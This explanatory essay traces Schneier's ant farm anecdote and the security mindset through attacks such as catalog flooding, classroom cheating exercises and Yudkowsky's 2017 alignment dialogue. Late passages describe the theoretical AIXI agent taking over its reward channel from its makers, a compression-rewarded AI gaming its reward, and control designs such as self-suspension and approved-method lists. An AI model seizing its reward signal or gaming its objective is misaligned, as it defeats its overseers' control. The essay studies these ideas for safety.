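# Schneier's ant farm story: live ants by mail as an example of attacker thinking

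## Schneier's ant farm story and the flaw it points to

The ant farm story is an anecdote that the American security expert Bruce Schneier published in March 2008 about a children's kit for keeping live ants, which came with a card for ordering the ants by mail. Schneier used it to introduce what he called the security mindset, the habit of asking how one could make a thing fail rather than, as an engineer does, how to make it work. Teachers of computer security adopted the story, and in 2017 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted it in a dialogue about computer security and AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

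Schneier was already well known in the field. According to a 2003 biographical note in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, he had written *Applied Cryptography* and *Secrets and Lies*, helped invent the Blowfish and Twofish encryption algorithms, and founded Counterpane, a network-monitoring company where he was chief technology officer. The essay with the ants ran in *Wired* on 20 March 2008, and five days later he posted it on his blog under a plainer title, *The Security Mindset*.

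In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm with a friend some years before. The maker, Uncle Milton Industries, had sold the kits since 1956. Instead of ants, the box contained a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the company would mail the ants there. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants through the post. Schneier replied that the really interesting thing was that the company would "send a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them to."

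Schneier does not say that he or anyone else ever had ants sent to a stranger, or that he asked the company what checks it made. The card is well attested. A 1988 Los Angeles Times article, *Uncle Milton Industries' Ant Farms Are Still Reaping Strong Sales*, describes the same arrangement, when the company was selling half a million kits a year. Schneier inferred from the card that the company would mail ants to anybody, which is reasonable if the card asked only for an address.

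One reader of the blog objected that they would never think to send someone a tube of ants. Schneier answered that most people wouldn't, but that some people will try to abuse any system, and a good security engineer has to anticipate them.

### The argument and two more examples

Schneier's essay contrasts good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make things work, with the security mindset, which involves thinking about how to make them fail. The security mindset depends on attacker thinking, also called adversarial thinking, which means imagining what someone with hostile aims could do with a system. Schneier says security professionals cannot walk into a shop without noticing how they might shoplift, or vote without trying to work out how to vote twice. They need not act on these thoughts, but a designer who never has them will miss most security problems. Schneier blames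 the lack of such thinking for insecure voting machines, medical devices, payment cards and internet protocols.

Several engineers who commented on the blog version thought this unfair to their profession, since good engineers study failure all the time. But a test engineer with 17 years at an electronics plant conceded part of Schneier's point, saying that the job involved constant worry about how equipment breaks down by itself and very little about how people might break it on purpose. Another commenter said that engineers ask what a flood or a lightning strike will do to a structure, while security people ask what an intelligent party will do to it. This explains the contrast better than the essay does, because an attacker can look for the weakest bolt in a bridge, whereas a heavy load would fall on it only by chance.

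Schneier also suspects that it is far easier to teach someone cryptography, safecracking or document forgery than to teach the habit of noticing where such knowledge applies. He cites no study for this opinion. Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach the habit in an undergraduate course at the University of Washington, and that course prompted the essay.

Attacker thinking also applies to systems with more at stake than ants. SmartWater is a liquid with a code unique to each bottle, which the maker assigns to one household or vehicle. The owner paints it on valuables so that police who recover a stolen item can read the code and find out whose it is. When Schneier (2005) first described the product in *Smart Water*, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

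SmartWater relies on the assumption that whoever applied the liquid owned the object, but the code shows only that liquid from a particular bottle got onto the object at some point. *Tagging Technology*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog, agreed that Schneier had a point but said that this did not make SmartWater useless, and that one has to think carefully about what can be deduced from a given fact. Almost three years after his first post, Schneier, in *SmartWater Works*, cited a university study of more than 100 criminals in which 74% of those interviewed said that SmartWater would deter them in future. What they said may not match what burglars do, and deterring burglars does not prevent someone from using SmartWater to frame a neighbour.

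The other example came from one of Kohno's students, who had posted it on the course blog a few days before the essay appeared. In the University of Washington's *Security Review* (2008) of a Toyota service center in Bellevue, she describes how her husband took her car in for repair and she walked over later to collect it. The attendant handed it over when she gave her last name. The dealership assumed that anyone who knows the name on the order has a right to the car, although a surname is not secret. A stricter rule, such as releasing a car only to the person who left it, would have prevented her from collecting her own car. Whether the dealership should tighten its rule depends on its liability and insurance, which Schneier regards as matters of technical knowledge. He thinks the important step was that the student noticed how easily she had got the car and asked who else could have done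 the same.

### What the ant card leaves unchecked

The ant card can be analysed in this way, though the essay does not do so. A customer buys a kit and finds the card inside. Someone, usually the customer or a child in the family, writes an address on the card and posts it to the company, which mails a tube of ants to that address. The card is fair evidence that somebody bought a kit and that the company owes somebody ants, but not that the person at the address asked for them. The company cannot tell a card sent by that person from one sent by a neighbour with a grudge. It uses the address the requester supplies, and in Schneier's account it never hears from the addressee.

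This usually does no harm, since the requester and the addressee are the same person or live in the same house. When they are not, the company still loses nothing, because the price of the kit has presumably covered the ants. The harm falls on the addressee, who had no part in the transaction, but it is small. Basic Fun's *Ant Watcher's Guide* (2023), the instruction sheet for the current version of the kit, warns that the ants can bite or sting. Basic Fun's *Support Center* adds that a sting can hurt but should have few lingering effects, that the ants live for one to three months, and that they cannot breed because federal rules forbid the company to ship queens. The computer scientist Ed Felten discussed how little harm the ants do in a reply to the essay.

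The company could close the gap by posting a letter to the address and holding the ants until someone there replied. This would add a second mailing to every order and lengthen the wait for a product that, by Basic Fun's current estimate, already takes three to six weeks to arrive. Some families would also lose the letter. A stranger could still have the company send the letter to anyone, though an unwanted letter is easier to deal with than unwanted ants.

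A stricter rule would be to mail ants only to the buyer. But when a shop sells the kit, the manufacturer does not know who the buyer is, so it would have to collect names at the till or stop selling through shops. The rule would also make the kit less suitable as a present. In 1988 the company's founder, Milton Levine, told the Los Angeles Times that grandparents who had once owned ant farms were buying them for their grandchildren. A buyer-only rule would refuse those grandchildren's requests for ants.

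Making the requester traceable costs a company less than checking the address. When a reader of the blog pointed out that Amazon would deliver 1,500 live ladybugs to anyone for $10, Schneier replied that ordering the ladybugs required a credit card number, whereas the ants could be sent completely anonymously. Requiring a card discourages pranksters who fear discovery, but it does not stop determined ones, because, as another reader soon remarked, malls and grocery stores sell credit cards for cash.

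The ant trade has since moved in this direction, probably for convenience. Instead of mailing in a card, the customer now enters a discount code in an online store. According to Uncle Milton's *Shipping FAQ*, the store charges a credit card when the customer places the order, and Basic Fun, which now makes the kit, emails the customer an order number. An order therefore leaves a payment record and an email address. Neither company mentions asking the person at the delivery address whether they want ants, and government rules do not require this check either. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Invertebrate Pets*, moving ants of any species between states requires a permit, but its purpose is to keep escaped ants from damaging crops and crowding out native species in the receiving state.

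In practice, the price of the kit has protected strangers from being sent large numbers of ants. Each kit contains one card, so sending a hundred unwanted tubes would mean buying a hundred kits, provided that the company refuses photocopies. Another maker, Insect Lore, now sets much the same limit with vouchers. Each voucher is good for 50 ants and carries an $8.95 fee, and Insect Lore asks customers with up to five vouchers to redeem each in a separate purchase. Such limits don't fix the flaw, but they make it expensive to exploit more than a few times.

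### The same flaw without the limit

Mail-order catalogs lack that protection. Firms hoping for orders send them free to anyone who asks, and asking on a website costs nothing. In late 2002 Alan Ralsky, known as the "spam king" for his business of sending unsolicited email, talked to the Detroit Free Press about his work and his large new house in Michigan. Readers of the technology news site Slashdot found the address, posted it, and signed him up for thousands of catalogs and brochures. Schwartz (2003) reported in the New York Times article *Cyberattacks With Offline Damage* that Ralsky was soon receiving hundreds of pounds of mail a day. According to Schneier, he could no longer find his real mail in it. "They've signed me up for every advertising campaign and mailing list there is," Ralsky complained in a follow-up story that the website Neowin reposted. He had asked a lawyer to sue.

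The prank was not new. Jim Gillogly (2003), replying to *Cyberattacks With Offline Damage* on a cryptography mailing list, recalled that angry internet users had played it in 1994 on Canter and Siegel, two lawyers who had sent one of the first mass advertisements online. The number of firms a person could reach from home had since grown. Each catalog firm assumed, as Uncle Milton did when mailing its ants, that a request bearing someone's address comes from that person.

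It had taken a crowd to bury Ralsky in mail, but Byers, Rubin and Kormann argued in *Defending against an Internet-based attack on the physical world* (2002) that one person with a simple program could do the same. They had thought of the attack in September 2000 and kept it to themselves until search engines began to offer programmers automated access, which made it much more likely that someone else would carry it out. In a test reported in their 2004 journal version, their software found all the address fields it needed on about 78% of the candidate web pages that a search returned, even though they had not tuned it for the task. Schneier put the number of request forms that a search could then find at more than 250,000.

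The 78% measures how many forms a program could read. The researchers describe no live attack, so the figure does not show how many catalogs would have arrived. Sue Brennan, a spokeswoman for the US Postal Service, told Schwartz that the scheme might well fail in practice because the major mailers had controls against such things. Rubin hoped she was right but doubted it, because an attack that ordered a single catalog from each of thousands of firms could do serious damage before anyone detected it. His answer seems stronger, since one firm's controls can catch fifty orders for the same house, but in this attack each firm would receive only one ordinary request.

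Every form does what its owner built it to do, so the attacker doesn't break into anything. For that reason, the researchers' lawyer thought the attack fell outside the usual notion of computer crime, which requires unauthorized access, although each false request might count as mail fraud.

As a defence, Byers and colleagues discuss adding a step that a person can complete and a program cannot, such as typing out the text shown in a distorted image. Yahoo and PayPal already used such tests to keep programs from registering accounts. The test brings back the tedium that had kept the old prank small, but it does not verify the address, and human pranksters such as the Slashdot readers would still have passed it. The researchers also consider having the Postal Service run decoy catalog sites, which could raise an alarm when many requests for one address came in together. They warn that someone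 might misuse such a system to hold up mail that a person wants.

A partial remedy existed in 2003, but Schneier expected that the catalog firms would not adopt it. The attack draws on many firms, each contributing very little, so adding the test would save a firm only the cost of a few wasted catalogs. There would have to be a great deal of fraud before the test paid for itself, and the firm does not bear the harm to the person buried in catalogs. Byers and colleagues observed the same mismatch and noted that the test could also lose a firm business. Schneier thought that a law against sending catalogs to people who had not requested them could change the firms' incentives, because each false request would become the firm's problem as well.

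## How readers and teachers used the story after 2008

### Harmless failures

Schneier's essay does not explain why anyone should care about misdirected ants. Ed Felten took up that question later the same month in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (Princeton CITP, 2008). He points out that even Schneier names no terrible consequence, but says that someone with the security mindset will still find the possibility irritating, feel that somebody should have done something about it, and remember it in case it matters later.

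Felten calls such cases harmless failures, meaning odd outcomes that an adversary can cause but that do no direct harm. Many never lead to anything, but a clever adversary can combine several into something dangerous, and Felten is surprised by how often this happens. Security people therefore try to get rid of harmless failures when they can. One of his readers immediately thought of the spammer whom strangers had signed up for catalogs.

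Felten's own example is donotreply.com, which had just been in the news. Companies often do not want replies to the emails they send customers, such as an airline's notice of a delay. The From address of an email need not be real, so some companies used donotreply@donotreply.com, although they did not own the domain. Then someone registered it and began to receive everything sent there. When a company got a customer's address wrong, the mail system returned a failure notice to the From address, and some of these notices contained a copy of the original email. In this way the domain's new owner received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

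Three problems together sent a customer's bank statement to a stranger, though each would have done little harm alone. A wrong address only means that a customer misses a message. A returned copy normally goes back to the company that wrote it, which already has the information. A false return address loses some replies that nobody was going to read.

Felten describes two ways to avoid this kind of trouble. A company could think carefully about what mail might go to donotreply.com and realise that some is dangerous. Or it could decide that no good can come of the failure, even though it looks harmless, and use a different address. The first approach works only if somebody thinks of every dangerous kind of mail, including undeliverable messages and the copies inside them. The second needs no such list, because no mail reaches a stranger. Felten says that the second always protects you, whereas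 the first protects you only if you are clever, and somebody out there is surely cleverer. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes blocking the attacks one can imagine from guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

"Always" is a little strong, since someone has to notice a failure before avoiding it. Felten assumes the companies did notice and thought it harmless. The first reader to comment on his post doubted this. The reader thought the companies expected people to obey the words "do not reply" and never considered that some people, or an automated system, would reply anyway. If so, advice to avoid harmless failures would not have helped them.

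Whether a flaw is worth fixing also depends on the cost of the fix. Another reader mentioned RFC 2606, a 1999 internet document that reserves certain domain names, such as those ending in .invalid, so that nobody can register them. Using one of those names costs almost nothing. Confirming each address before mailing ants would have cost Uncle Milton a letter per order, so it is much less obvious that the company should have prevented the failure.

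### The engineers' objection

Felten's readers also revived a complaint that engineers had made on Schneier's blog, that good engineering has always meant planning for failure. One commenter there had cited Henry Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, which another remembered as required reading in the first year of university. A reader called Richard made the case more strongly on Princeton CITP's blog, arguing that in systems where many things happen at once, chance is already harder to defend against than a human attacker, because the flaws will show up over billions of events. Richard treated possible failures as if they were deliberate attacks, even when there was no attacker.

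Another reader gave an example in which chance and an adversary produce very different results. Some document formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with the same random sequence of bytes. The program that opens the document reads the sequence at the start and looks for its next occurrence. If the sequence is 32 bytes long and properly random, it will essentially never appear inside the attachment by accident, so a programmer may reasonably not check for it.

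But if the program builds the sequence from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, someone who can find these out may be able to predict the sequence and put it in the middle of a file. When the victim attaches that file to a document, any program that opens the document will stop at the planted marker and misread whatever follows. The reader estimated that this could raise the chance of a match from one in 2^192, a 58-digit number, to at least one in a hundred.

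This answers most engineers but not Richard. An engineer who asks how often the failure will happen by chance can dismiss it, but will be wrong once someone wants to cause it. One who treats every failure as an attack would ask who could predict the marker and would probably find the flaw, but is already doing what Schneier recommends. The remaining dispute is over how many engineers work like this, and neither side offers figures.

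Attackers do not necessarily deserve most of the attention. Pat Cahalan, the commenter on Schneier's blog who had contrasted floods and lightning with intelligent opponents, added that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, so in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer. Building things and thinking about how to break them are also hard to combine. Emmett Shear, a programmer who had founded a company and was in charge of its security, said he could not do both on the same day.

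### Teaching the habit

Schneier had often wondered how much of the security mindset is innate. Kohno tried to teach it in his University of Washington course by encouraging students to post security reviews of whatever they liked on a shared blog. Besides the Toyota service center, Schneier mentions reviews of smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes, dorm rooms and OnStar, General Motors' in-car communication service.

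The students chose their own subjects, so nobody had told them there was a flaw to find, just as nobody had told Schneier when he looked at the ant card. But the reviews only show what students wrote during a course that encouraged such writing. They might have noticed as much before the course began, or stopped noticing when it ended.

Teachers still use the essay in this way. Carleton College's fall 2024 assignment *Practicing your security mindset* asks students who have read it to post two observations of their own in a class chat channel, one before the midterm break and one after. A sentence or two is usually enough, and the ideas can be unspectacular or devious. Each post earns three points regardless of its quality. That seems sensible if the aim is to get students to look around more often, but the marks don't measure how well they observe.

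In *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* (2011), Conti and Caroland describe a more theatrical exercise they ran in a new US government course on cyber warfare. The title comes from an unwinnable training mission in *Star Trek*, which Captain Kirk beats by reprogramming the simulation. The students had 24 hours to prepare to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory, according to Boing Boing's *Students assigned to cheat on exam use doctored Little Brother cover* (2012). When the students protested, the instructors said they expected everyone to cheat, alone or together, and would fail anyone they caught.

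The instructors caught none of the 20 students. One student won a prize for the best method by printing a false cover for a course book, with digits replacing parts of the text in the same font and colour, and sticking the cover on with hair spray. Another noticed that the instructors did not hand out an official exam sheet, so the student wrote out the answer beforehand and turned it in. A third memorised ten digits and made up the other ninety, correctly assuming that the instructors would be too lazy to check them all.

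The student who made up ninety digits had found a weakness much like the one in the ant card. The instructors took ten correct digits as a sign that the rest were correct, just as Uncle Milton took an address on a card as a sign that someone there wanted ants. A reader of Schneier's blog calculated that checking just three digits at the end would have cut a bluffer's chances to one in a thousand.

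Conti and Caroland also had students pick padlocks and list alternative uses for a fork. They write that cheating exercises "provide long term remembrance" and teach students how to evaluate a system, but give no data for either claim. Their failure to catch anyone cheating is weak evidence of the students' skill, because Conti and Caroland say they did not try very hard.

In *Teaching the Security Mindset*, Schneier (2012) passed the exercise on to his readers. One of them, the computer science professor Alan Kaminsky, complained that papers on teaching methods usually make sweeping claims without data, and proposed a test. Twenty students who had done the exercise and twenty who had not would each do a task a year later that called for attacker thinking, such as developing a secure system. Someone would then evaluate how secure the forty systems were. Kaminsky doubted that the groups would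 differ.

Another reader agreed that the evidence was missing but thought that almost any lesson lasting a few hours would fail such a test. That is probably right, and with twenty students in each group, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance. A negative result would therefore not prove the exercise useless, but it would count against the claim that students remember it long term, which is the claim Kaminsky's test addresses.

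Kaminsky's test also has the merit of asking students to build something. The exam asked them only to break something, and one of Schneier's readers objected that the security mindset is supposed to help people design secure things. Four years earlier, a reader of Felten's post had made the related point that hackers are often very good engineers but generally have strikingly little insight into how to design secure systems.

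### The Birmingham exam

The University of Birmingham ran a version of Conti and Caroland's exam and reported more evidence about it. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking by Having Students Circumvent Exam Rules* (2024), Bowden, Chothia and colleagues describe asking students in an advanced third-year security module for the first sixty digits of pi. The students had two weeks' notice, and the exam was worth 2% of the module mark. Conti and Caroland had encouraged their students to break the rules, but the Birmingham team wanted students to get around them, so it wrote rules with deliberate loopholes and promised to enforce them exactly as written.

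One rule forbade students to talk to anyone else in the exam room, so they could still talk to people outside it. Another required students to stay in their seats once they sat down, so anyone who never sat down could walk around. The list of banned devices included laptops, tablets and smartphones but not servers, and one student brought a server. Another student baked a pie decorated with shapes that encoded the digits by their number of edges. One group hung the answer from a drone and flew it outside the window.

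The students also found a loophole the team had not planned. They suggested answering the question by writing the words "the first 60 digits of pi". The team accepted this as a valid reading of its rules and then banned it, because everyone could have copied it.

All 86 students who took the exam passed. Of the 68 who filled in a survey afterwards, 64 described their methods, and 48 of those (75%) had used a loophole. Eight had broken a rule and got away with it. Nine had picked up the answer from other students' solutions, and some of those nine had arrived with no plan. In the same survey, 83% said the purpose of the exercise was very clear, and 83% called the exercise very enjoyable.

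Bowden and colleagues take the large share of loopholes as a sign that students had understood the point, and conclude that the exam was a successful teaching method. The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. These students had already been studying attacks in the module, the instructions encouraged them to get around the rules, and they risked failing the exam for breaking a rule but not for using a loophole. Everyone passed, so the pass rate doesn't show which students were good attackers. The invigilators had also agreed to be lenient, so a student caught breaking a rule could stop and try something else.

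The exam results show that students who are told to look for flaws will find them, including one that their teachers had missed. The exam had no comparison group and no later test, so it cannot show whether students gained a skill or kept it. Bowden and colleagues also want a more exact measure of the benefit, and plan to compare the complexity of students' solutions with their results in the whole module.

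Neither exam tested whether students would notice a flaw without prompting. Conti and Caroland considered an exam that would have come closer, one that students could pass only by deciding for themselves to cheat. They decided against it because it would have put students in an unfair ethical dilemma, and because they expected most students to take it honestly and fail.

In more recent, related research, *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) compared groups after a very short training in security and the risks of AI, and reported gains of 25.3% on questions about integrity and 44.4% on questions about ethical responsibility. The questions came right after the training and asked what people would do, so the gains may not last or affect behaviour. *EduSOC* (2026) measured the knowledge and confidence of 50 students before and after they used a simulated security operations center, an office where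 staff watch for and respond to attacks.

In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), students received feedback on the security of AI-written code. Twenty-one students answered surveys both before and after the feedback. Ten expressed distrust of such code before it and 15 did after, and their reasons became more specific. The researchers treat the answers as reflection on the feedback, not as a test of behaviour.

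*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a class exercise in which students reviewed "skills", which are packages of instructions, settings and code that an AI agent can load. Students who felt confident beforehand were not necessarily well prepared. Afterwards, six respondents were more specific about what to check. The researchers concluded that students already had the habit of inspecting things and needed to apply it to something new. Schneier had thought the habit harder to teach than the technical knowledge. The results hint at the opposite for people who have already studied security, though the class was small and the evidence comes from a survey.

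### One habit or several

The security mindset is hard to measure without agreement on what it consists of. Schoenmakers, Greene, Stutterheim and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of it. The interviews suggested three connected parts. Monitoring is watching for oddities that might matter to security, investigating is looking deeper to find the flaw behind an oddity, and evaluating is judging how much the flaw matters in a larger context.

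Schneier's remark about the ants is mostly monitoring, since he doesn't report investigating what checks the company made. Felten supplied the evaluation, judging that the ants were harmless but that tolerating such failures was risky. Kohno's student did more of the work herself, since her review also considers how someone might steal a car and whether the dealership's lax security makes sense. The pi exams mainly called for investigation, because the instructors had already pointed out the system to attack.

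Schoenmakers and colleagues report that the three parts develop differently and have different consequences. Most of what the professionals said about the mindset was positive, but they also mentioned pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to personal relationships. Some of Schneier's readers had recognised such problems in 2008. One had thought about how to steal from a store because preventing theft had been part of their work, and missed out on several jobs after telling interviewers so. Brad Templeton, who claimed to have the security mindset, thought it was often a curse for society and wrote that a world run by it would be an armed camp with a moat.

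All 21 professionals believed they had the mindset. Their interviews can therefore show how such people see themselves, but not whether they find more flaws than colleagues who make no such claim, or whether monitoring, investigating and evaluating are parts of a single trait.

In *Against Mindset* (2018), Arne Padmos argues that the security field has adopted the idea of a single attitude that lets people think like an attacker, with little evidence that the description is suitable. The paper instead proposes several attitudes, each linked to a security role in developing a system, and uses them to help plan courses.

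The interviews fit this proposal better than one might expect, given that the study treats the security mindset as a single thing. If the three parts develop in different ways, a person may be quick to notice oddities but poor at judging which ones matter. A teacher who followed Padmos would start from the student's future job. Someone who tests finished products, for example, needs practice in finding flaws, while someone who decides what to fix needs practice in judging whether fixing a flaw like the one in the ant card is worth the cost of an extra letter.

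## Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue: why noticing the ants is the easier half

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the security mindset into two parts and put the ant story in the easier one, six years before Schoenmakers and colleagues divided the mindset into three. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then mainly studied AI alignment. He wrote *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* as a conversation between two fictional characters at a conference hotel. Amber is a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral is a computer security professional who argues for Yudkowsky's views.

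AI safety writing had drawn on Schneier's essay before Yudkowsky's dialogue. *AI safety mindset*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, opens with Schneier's line contrasting engineering with the security mindset. It includes his SmartWater example but not the ants.

The ants appear about two-thirds of the way through the dialogue. By then Coral has described ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. She has also described a harder skill, which Amber later suggests calling deep security: designing a system so that its safety rests on as few doubtful assumptions as possible. Coral also describes "happy innocents", who picture how their system will work and cannot imagine how it might fail, even when asked. Amber asks whether there are degrees in between. Coral answers that some ordinary paranoids invent stranger and more workable attacks than others, and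 quotes Schneier on the ants and SmartWater as examples.

Spotting the ant trick is therefore an example of ordinary paranoia done well. Coral warns that someone who spots "the chance to have ants mailed to people" may still miss the problem with donotreply.com, the domain through which a stranger received bank statements.

### What chance misses and a search finds

Early in the dialogue, Amber asks why security needs its own methods, since programmers already try to stop their systems from crashing. Coral answers with a calculation. A program that takes in one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, has 2^8,000 possible inputs, which is about 10^2,400. If 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer did not intend, there are far more of these inputs than atoms in the observable universe, but a random input has only one chance in 10^2,300 of being one of them. A tester who had tried a billion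 random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27, and would almost certainly have found none of them.

An attacker who understands the program chooses inputs deliberately. Amber later mentions the buffer overflow, in which a programmer forgets to limit the length of a piece of text. The attacker sends text long enough to overwrite the place where the program keeps the address of the code it will run next. If that address is eight bytes long, random text would match a particular address about once in 18 quintillion tries, but an attacker who has worked out the right address can put it in the text.

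Amber concludes that security is hard because the adversary may be smarter than the programmer. Coral calls this almost right, but thinks the optimization matters more than the adversary. The attacker's cleverness makes no difference if no input makes the system misbehave. But if some inputs do, anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes may reach them, whether or not a person is behind it. The dialogue and its sequel call this kind of selection optimization pressure.

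Arbital gives an example without an attacker. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, acts to maximize the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would control the channel and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the channel from them. AIXI would not be malfunctioning, or hostile in any ordinary sense, because it is defined to maximize reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, and the example shows what follows from a definition rather than how any real system behaves.

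The same page criticizes a suggestion by another AI researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber, that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would do science and make art. Such an AI could earn far more reward by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had thought of activities that he valued and that would earn some reward, but he had not looked for the one that would earn the most.

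### Passwords and the deeper half

Coral explains deep security with a file of usernames and passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines someone reading the file and moves it to a specially protected part of the disk. The passwords are then safe only if nobody can read that part. Coral distrusts this assumption because the code protecting that part runs less often than ordinary code and so may contain more bugs, and because there may be a way to reach the data without going through that code.

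Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt a password to check it, so it must keep the key somewhere. An attacker now has to steal both the file and the key, or trick the computer into decrypting the file. The design still depends on parts of the disk staying unreadable.

Coral asks why Amber doesn't hide seven keys in seven places. Suppose a thief has one chance in ten of getting any particular key. If the thefts were independent, the chance of getting all seven would be one in ten million. But a thief who has read the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the real chance may not be far below one in ten. The extra code can even make theft more likely, since the section that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

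The better solution is for the computer to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file can't log in by typing what it contains.

Hashing removes the assumption that nobody can read the file, but it assumes instead that nobody can reverse the hash and that the passwords are hard to guess. This is a good exchange because cryptographers have spent years attacking the standard hash functions, while perhaps only its programmer has examined the special disk code. Amber says that hashing makes the system simpler, and Coral replies that it makes the reasoning about the system simpler.

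Coral would still protect the disk in case the hash turned out to be broken, and would also add a salt, a random string that the computer combines with each password before hashing it. In Arbital's example, the password is "rainbow" and the salt is "Q4bL", so the computer hashes "Q4bLrainbow", which will not be in a thief's ready-made table of hashed common passwords. The salt is stored next to the hash, so the thief can still try common words against that one user.

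Amber objects that hashing looks like a cleverer idea of the same kind, not a different way of thinking. Coral admits that the line may be fuzzy and that dividing the security mindset this way is Yudkowsky's own idea, but suspects that many people will never manage the deeper half. The only support for this in the dialogue is professional experience. An anecdote on the Arbital page suggests that people can at least acquire ordinary paranoia. Philip Zimmermann, who invented the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought no government could break. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

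### What Felten saw in the ants

Coral's other main example of deep security is donotreply.com, which Yudkowsky quotes at length from Felten's post on Princeton CITP's blog. The quotation begins just after Felten's paragraph about the ants, where he wrote that the story "illustrates another aspect of the security mindset", meaning the urge to get rid of failures that look harmless. Felten then used the email case to show why that urge is sound. The dialogue presents donotreply.com as an example of the harder skill and, some pages later, the ants as an example of the easier one, so someone who reads only the dialogue cannot tell that Felten drew the deeper lesson from the ants.

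Coral's warning still holds. Schneier's remark describes something an attacker could do, and a person might make it without wanting to redesign the order card. Felten was bothered by a flaw even though he could name no serious use for it, which is much closer to deep security. Whether the ant story belongs to the easier or the harder half depends on what someone does after noticing the ants.

Coral describes a similar attitude among the developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, who treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid would first ask whether anyone could use the bug to steal data. Someone who thinks in terms of deep security would take the crash as proof that their beliefs about the code are false, and that they no longer know what else the code might do.

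A deep solution for the ants would let the company stop relying on the address. If the ants came in the box, nobody could have them sent to a stranger. But one of Felten's readers pointed out that a kit might sit on a store shelf for years, and the ants would die. Password hashing also removes an assumption, and it takes a computer almost no work, but most assumptions are harder to remove.

### Writing down a safety story

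Amber asks how to train deep security. Coral knows of exercises for ordinary paranoia, such as the pi exam, but has only what Coral calls a screwy piece of advice for deep security. Coral suggests writing down the safety story, which is the chain of reasoning and factual assumptions behind the belief that a system is safe, and then asking whether one really believes each assumption.

The assumptions have to be neutral facts. Amber's first attempt, that the login system works to keep out attackers, only states the result that Amber wants. Saying that a password is too hard to guess or has enough entropy has the same fault, because "too hard" and "enough" depend on the designer's wishes. Coral was hoping to hear that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. A password has 50 bits of entropy if it is chosen at random from 2^50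 possibilities, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

Coral then breaks the second statement down into three parts: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These figures support the claim if the one-second limit applies to each connection. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so 300,000 connections allow about 778 billion guesses. If there are 2^50 equally likely passwords, the attacker has a 0.07% chance of finding a particular one. Even a trillion guesses would give less than a 0.1% chance.

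"Equally likely" is an assumption that 50 bits of entropy does not guarantee, because entropy is an average. Suppose one user in ten chooses "password" and the rest choose at random from 2^56 possibilities. The entropy of a user's password is then almost 51 bits, but an attacker who guesses "password" first will open one account in ten.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to use the login page. Someone who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on their own computers, where the one-second limit does not apply. At ten billion guesses a second, they would get through all 2^50 passwords in about 31 hours. A designer who wants the system to stay secure after a theft needs longer passwords or a hash that is deliberately slow to compute. This gap is easy to see once the assumptions are written down, which is a good argument for Coral's exercise. But Coral admits that it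 is a wild guess that the exercise trains deep security, and nobody in the dialogue tests it.

### From passwords to AI

Yudkowsky says in the dialogue that he is trying to write down similar assumptions for alignment, and steps out of character to give two examples. In the first, he had been discussing how to measure how fast an AI system was improving itself, so that it would not get too far overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought a system was unlikely to gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, and that the system should measure its improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the progress.

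This design no longer assumes that the system will improve more slowly than people can react. It still assumes that the measurement is accurate and that the suspension works, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that some other mistake could make the design fail. The set amount must also be small enough that the system is harmless when it stops.

His second example is a system that uses only methods an operator has approved, rather than one that avoids methods an operator has forbidden. A list of forbidden methods is safe only if the operator thinks of every dangerous method or notices it in time to forbid it. With a list of approved methods, the system can't use a new method until the operator approves it, however suddenly the system discovers it. The operator still has to understand what the approved methods could do, including in combination. Felten thought that harmless failures become dangerous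 when they are combined.

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks how much this matters for a completely new kind of system. Coral says a smart ordinary paranoid building a simple system connected to the internet can look up the usual defences, use software that professionals have checked, and "not do too horribly". For example, a programmer can use password hashing without being able to invent it. A new kind of system has no best practices to look up, so its builders have to find the deep solutions themselves. Coral says ordinary paranoia "absolutely would not do it".

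Amber has invested in such a project, a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, answers worries about fraud by saying that of course the company won't program the drones to give money to just anyone. Uncle Milton could have given a similar answer about its ants. Coral thinks hiring a security adviser would not save the project, and that building the drones securely would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Yudkowsky gives no source for these figures.

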